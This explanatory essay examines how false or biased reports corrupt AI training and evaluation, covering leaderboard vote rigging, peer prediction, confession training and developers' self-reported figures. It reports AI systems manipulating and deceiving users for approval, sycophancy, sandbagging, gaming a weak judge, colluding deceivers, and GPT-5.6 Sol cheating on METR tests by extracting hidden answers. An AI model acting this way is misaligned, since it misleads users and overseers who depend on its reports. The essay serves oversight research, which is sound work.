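A few hundred votes can change a model's rank. With 1.7 million votes and 129 models, each model has taken part in about 26,000 contests on average. If a model has won half of them, 260 extra losses reduce its win rate from 50% to 49.5%, or by about 3.4 points on the site's rating scale. A difference that small is almost no indication of quality, but it's enough to put the model below one that was rated 3 points lower. Cheats would have less to gain if the leaderboard reported such models as tied.

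Min and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in September 2024. The site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. Daily limits on votes from one internet address can stop someone who needs 10,000 interactions but are a weaker obstacle to someone who needs a few hundred votes. The team tested several more defences and concluded that the site still needed stronger ones. The simulation used old votes, so it doesn't show how many of the false votes the live site would have caught.

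Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on countermeasures. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the site was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests to its existing bot protection and rate limits. Huang and colleagues estimated that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive. The measures don't set a firm limit on ε, since a determined person can still obtain accounts or pay other people to vote.

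### Sincere votes that mislead

Even if a platform removed every fake account and dishonest vote, training on the remaining votes could still make a model behave badly, because people sometimes sincerely approve of answers that harm them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

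If 60% of 1,000 users approve of a chatbot's answers, and manipulation raises approval among 20 susceptible users from 60% to 100%, overall approval rises to 60.8%. Training for approval therefore favours manipulation. All 1,000 users reported what they really thought, so the corrupted fraction is zero, and there are no false reports for a robust estimator or a strategyproof rule to deal with.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and filtering out harmful answers with other language models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The experiments used 2024 models and simulated users, so they showed that training on approval could lead to harmful behavior but did not measure how often this happened in products.

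A milder version of the problem soon affected ChatGPT's users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to fake accounts or dishonest votes.

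## Relying on what AI systems report about themselves

AI systems also supply reports. A coding agent says it has finished a task, a chatbot says when asked whether it followed its instructions, and one language model grades another's answers. Developers publish figures about their models, sometimes measured by those same models.

Defences against false reports depend on some mix of four conditions: liars supply a limited share of the records, reporters don't all go wrong together, the learner can check some of the truth, and the learner knows what the reporters want. Often none of these conditions holds for a self-report, which is a statement by an AI system or its developer about its own conduct, abilities or performance. But developers, unlike people who run surveys, can test the same system on thousands of cases where they already know the truth.

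### One system counts as one reporter

If a company asks its AI agent whether it broke any rules last night, the company gets one record from one reporter. The corrupted fraction ε is 0 if the answer is honest and 1 if it is false. Robust estimation offers no protection here, because the median of one answer is that answer and a filter has nothing to compare it with.

Asking 100 copies of the agent may still count as consulting only one source. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With 100 separate runs, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one over 99.9% of the time. Repetition averages out the randomness between runs but not the model's preference for the wrong answer, just as a larger survey sample doesn't remove a bias that the respondents share.

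*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) studied this effect on difficult mathematics and science questions. It compared how often runs of one model agreed on a wrong answer with how often they would agree if each run only followed the model's preference on that question. For models with openly available weights, this preference explained essentially all of the agreement. Runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family agreed more often than the preference could explain. In both cases, agreement among runs partly reflected the model rather than the answer.

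Copies also share their training and usually their instructions, so whatever leads one to misreport may lead them all to. In this they resemble the survey agency that is either entirely corrupt or entirely honest. A tester who runs 100 copies therefore has no basis for assuming that at most ten will lie.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies should help, but less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared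 with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs were different. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

A standard formula turns such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges are equally reliable and the average correlation between two judges' errors is c, their combined verdict carries about as much information as

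k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. If c is 0, the result is k. If c is 1, as with copies that always err together, the result is 1 however many copies vote.

| Panel | Average correlation | Independent votes | Limit with unlimited similar judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The first row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Even if all nine gave the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, a unanimous verdict would have been right 85% of the time (290 of 341), which makes it useful evidence, but far weaker than agreement among nine independent judges.

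The second row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used models with public weights to judge which of two answers was better. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. A tester therefore can't assume that a panel is independent because it looks varied, and has to measure how correlated the judges' errors are on items with known answers.

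*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but identifying that model required an answer key, which people who rely on a vote usually lack.

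Consensus can still be a good method. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models could identify correct reasoning better than models trained to grade each step. Its panel of four models was unanimous and wrong on only 2% to 3% of 198 problems, but a check that looks only for disagreement cannot find these errors. In one of them, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

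Shared errors also distort the grades that one model gives another. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses all 20 that the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, as on the first leaderboard, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct and gives the weaker model a score of 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets all of the judge's 80 right, plus 10 that the judge misses. The judge marks those 10 as wrong but, at the same rate of agreement, marks 6 of the remaining 10 as correct, for a score of 86 instead of 90. The judge's scores therefore put the two models 14 points apart, when the true gap is 30.

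Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model separately, using known answers.

These measurements cover only mistakes. Nobody has shown that models which share errors would also share a tendency to misreport their own conduct. But a tester who wants to treat several models' reports as independent needs evidence that they are, and the available evidence on mistakes suggests they are not.

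### Peer prediction for language models

Because peer prediction needs no answer key, it is attractive for testing a model that is more capable than any trusted judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, then estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant scores

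log Pr(target's answer | own answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

summed over the targets and experts. If reading an answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers it from 10% to 5%, the score is −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. Their theorem assumes that each participant holds a single private answer and can only report it or alter it. Participants therefore have no irrelevant cue to copy, such as an essay's length, so the theorem is consistent with the finding that raters can increase their payoff by copying one.

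The theorem also assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem drops this assumption and guarantees that nobody can gain more than a small amount g by lying, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

(16(I + L)/g) × log((I + L)/g + a/δ).

I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far beliefs differ, a is the number of possible answers, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With I + L = 2, g = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to its results.

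The researchers used 37,079 questions across 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that had a high peer-prediction score and one that had a low score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

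In other experiments, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more and gets a lower score.

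A larger expert can give less reliable scores than a small one. Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but those from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

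Another test paired an honest copy of a model with a copy instructed to deceive. The share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher ranged from 44% to 81% across 36 combinations of expert and participant. At 81%, a tester who counts wins over 100 questions will almost certainly identify the honest copy, but at 44%, asking more questions makes the deceptive copy more likely to come out ahead. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by trying candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs a small answer key even though it was designed to avoid one.

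Collusion is a larger gap. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover "unilateral deception", not collusion. In one experiment with four participants, the scores penalised a single deceptive model but rewarded deceptive models when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher against two deceivers, but the results against three were mixed. A tester can't fix this by adding copies of the same model, since the copies may all be deceptive. A tester who uses a panel of different models needs a reason to believe that most of them are honest.

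Most of the deceptive models in these tests had been instructed to deceive. One had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, and the method worked on it too. None had been trained to beat the peer-prediction score. The score therefore needs testing against models trained to raise it without becoming more truthful, just as a data filter needs testing against attacks designed to evade it.

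### Training models to disclose their own violations

Developers can also reward a model for reporting honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that follows the model's main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

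OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, which, as OpenAI words it, is a share of all cases and not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half the cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, and if it broke them in a fifth, 22%. OpenAI says almost all of the failures came from genuine confusion, for instance about an ambiguous instruction. If so, they were honest mistakes and not falsified reports, but a false "fully complied" misinforms the user equally in either case.

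A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared the model's confessions before and after training with a newer version of the method. When the model had misbehaved, training made it significantly more likely to name the behaviour as a failure and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved, because even the untrained model seldom confessed to something it hadn't done.

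Results on one test, which concerned sandbagging, appeared to get worse. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, in this case to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was the most important thing for a reader to know.

OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The model being trained had to write sentences with a specified number of words, and a weak model that counted badly judged them. The trained model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model reported nearly 100% of its failures.

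Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing probabilities. If a false denial gets past the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This is likely for word counts, because a judge that miscounts the words in a whole letter can still check the one sentence that the confession points to.

By the same reasoning, the method could fail when a false denial is more likely to convince the judge than an honest confession. Suppose the judge would miss a subtle fault 99% of the time and, because the fault is hard to explain, would reject an honest account of it 5% of the time. Denial then succeeds 99% of the time and confession 95%, so training favours denial. Confessions should therefore work best for faults that the judge had some chance of finding anyway. Harder cases need a stronger judge or training tasks where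 the developer planted the fault and knows the answer.

Confessions also do not prevent the violations they reveal, and they cover only what the developer thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that a small amount of training to admit harmless errors can also lead a model to disclose more serious things. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it a second objective alongside its ordinary task, told it to keep that objective secret, and questioned it afterwards.

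Before the extra training, the model never reported the hidden objective. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely reported having one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of reports that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training did not change how likely the model was to pursue the objective.

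Direct multiple-choice questions about hidden objectives worked better than questions about harm, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. More importantly, the hidden objectives came from written instructions, and the model admitted to having them whether or not it had carried them out, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would disclose an objective it had picked up in training and never seen in writing.

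### When a model cheats on a test of its abilities

A test score can also rest on a kind of self-report. Submitting a solution is in effect a claim to have done the task, which an automatic checker then accepts or rejects. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

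METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
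|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of how METR treats the suspect records. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure may be too high, since cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success, or too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

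METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so after the outside measurement failed, the conclusion depended partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be about confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

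METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see. If a future model showed much less cheating, METR would worry that the model had merely become better at avoiding detection. A drop in detected false reports is therefore good news only if the share of false reports that get detected hasn't fallen too.

### Developers' figures about their own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from within AI companies. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by those companies. A developer that publishes a figure for this speedup is reporting on itself, and outsiders can't compare the figure with reports from others who have access to the same facts.

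In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

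Anthropic's raters put under 1% of the work at "leads" in February, so if they rated both months in the same way, they can't have wrongly promoted more than about 1% of the work that month. A fixed tendency to exaggerate therefore can't explain the rise. But by August, most of the remaining work was only one level below "leads", where a wrong promotion is easiest to make. If the raters promoted 10% of the work that didn't qualify and missed none that did, the true August share would be (0.26 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 18%, which is still a large increase from under 1%.

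We can't infer from Anthropic's motives whether an error would make the figure too high or too low. A high figure advertises Claude's abilities and supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, but a low one might reassure customers and regulators. A learner who can't tell which result the reporter prefers can't correct for that preference or design a rule that removes it.

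Anthropic reported that its online monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August. That rate counts only what the monitor detected, so it is weak evidence of how many harmful decisions the monitor let through. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a human. AI systems therefore did nearly all of the checking of AI systems, and the share of harmful decisions they catch matters more than the number they block.

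Surveying employees instead of asking models doesn't solve the problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites research showing that calibrated answers are hard to get from such surveys. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes on capital. An accountant can verify spending more easily than a judgement about who led a project.

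### Checks that make a self-report usable

A self-report is much more useful when there is a separate record to compare it with. For an AI agent, this could be a log of its actions that it can't edit, or a set of tests it can't read. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of an expected answer shows why the agent shouldn't be able to read the tests, since a checker the model can access is not a separate record.

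Checks on AI systems' reports, like checks on human reporters, have to be unpredictable, and test tasks should look like ordinary work. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so a model's honesty on an obvious test may be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

With both in place, random checks can measure how often an agent's reports are false, whatever its motives. If the tester thoroughly examines 300 randomly chosen reports of success and finds 15 false, about 5% of such reports are false, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The estimate applies only to that version of the agent and that mix of tasks, so the tester needs a new sample when either changes.

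Admissions of misconduct need the same correction for missed cases and false alarms as the flags from a survey check. Suppose a model admits to a violation in 3% of its tasks, including 1% of the tasks where it committed none. If it admits 90% of its violations in real work, as it does in tests with planted ones, the true rate is about 2.2%. If it admits only 30%, the true rate is about 6.9%. The planted tests don't show how often the model admits violations in real work, so the tester also has to examine a random sample of real tasks where it reported none.

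An outside evaluator could check a developer's figures in the same way, by sampling a few hundred pieces of work without notice and rating them again. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own staff, which would make such checks possible. The evaluators would also need the right to publish what they find, because a developer that can veto unfavourable results still controls which figures the public sees.
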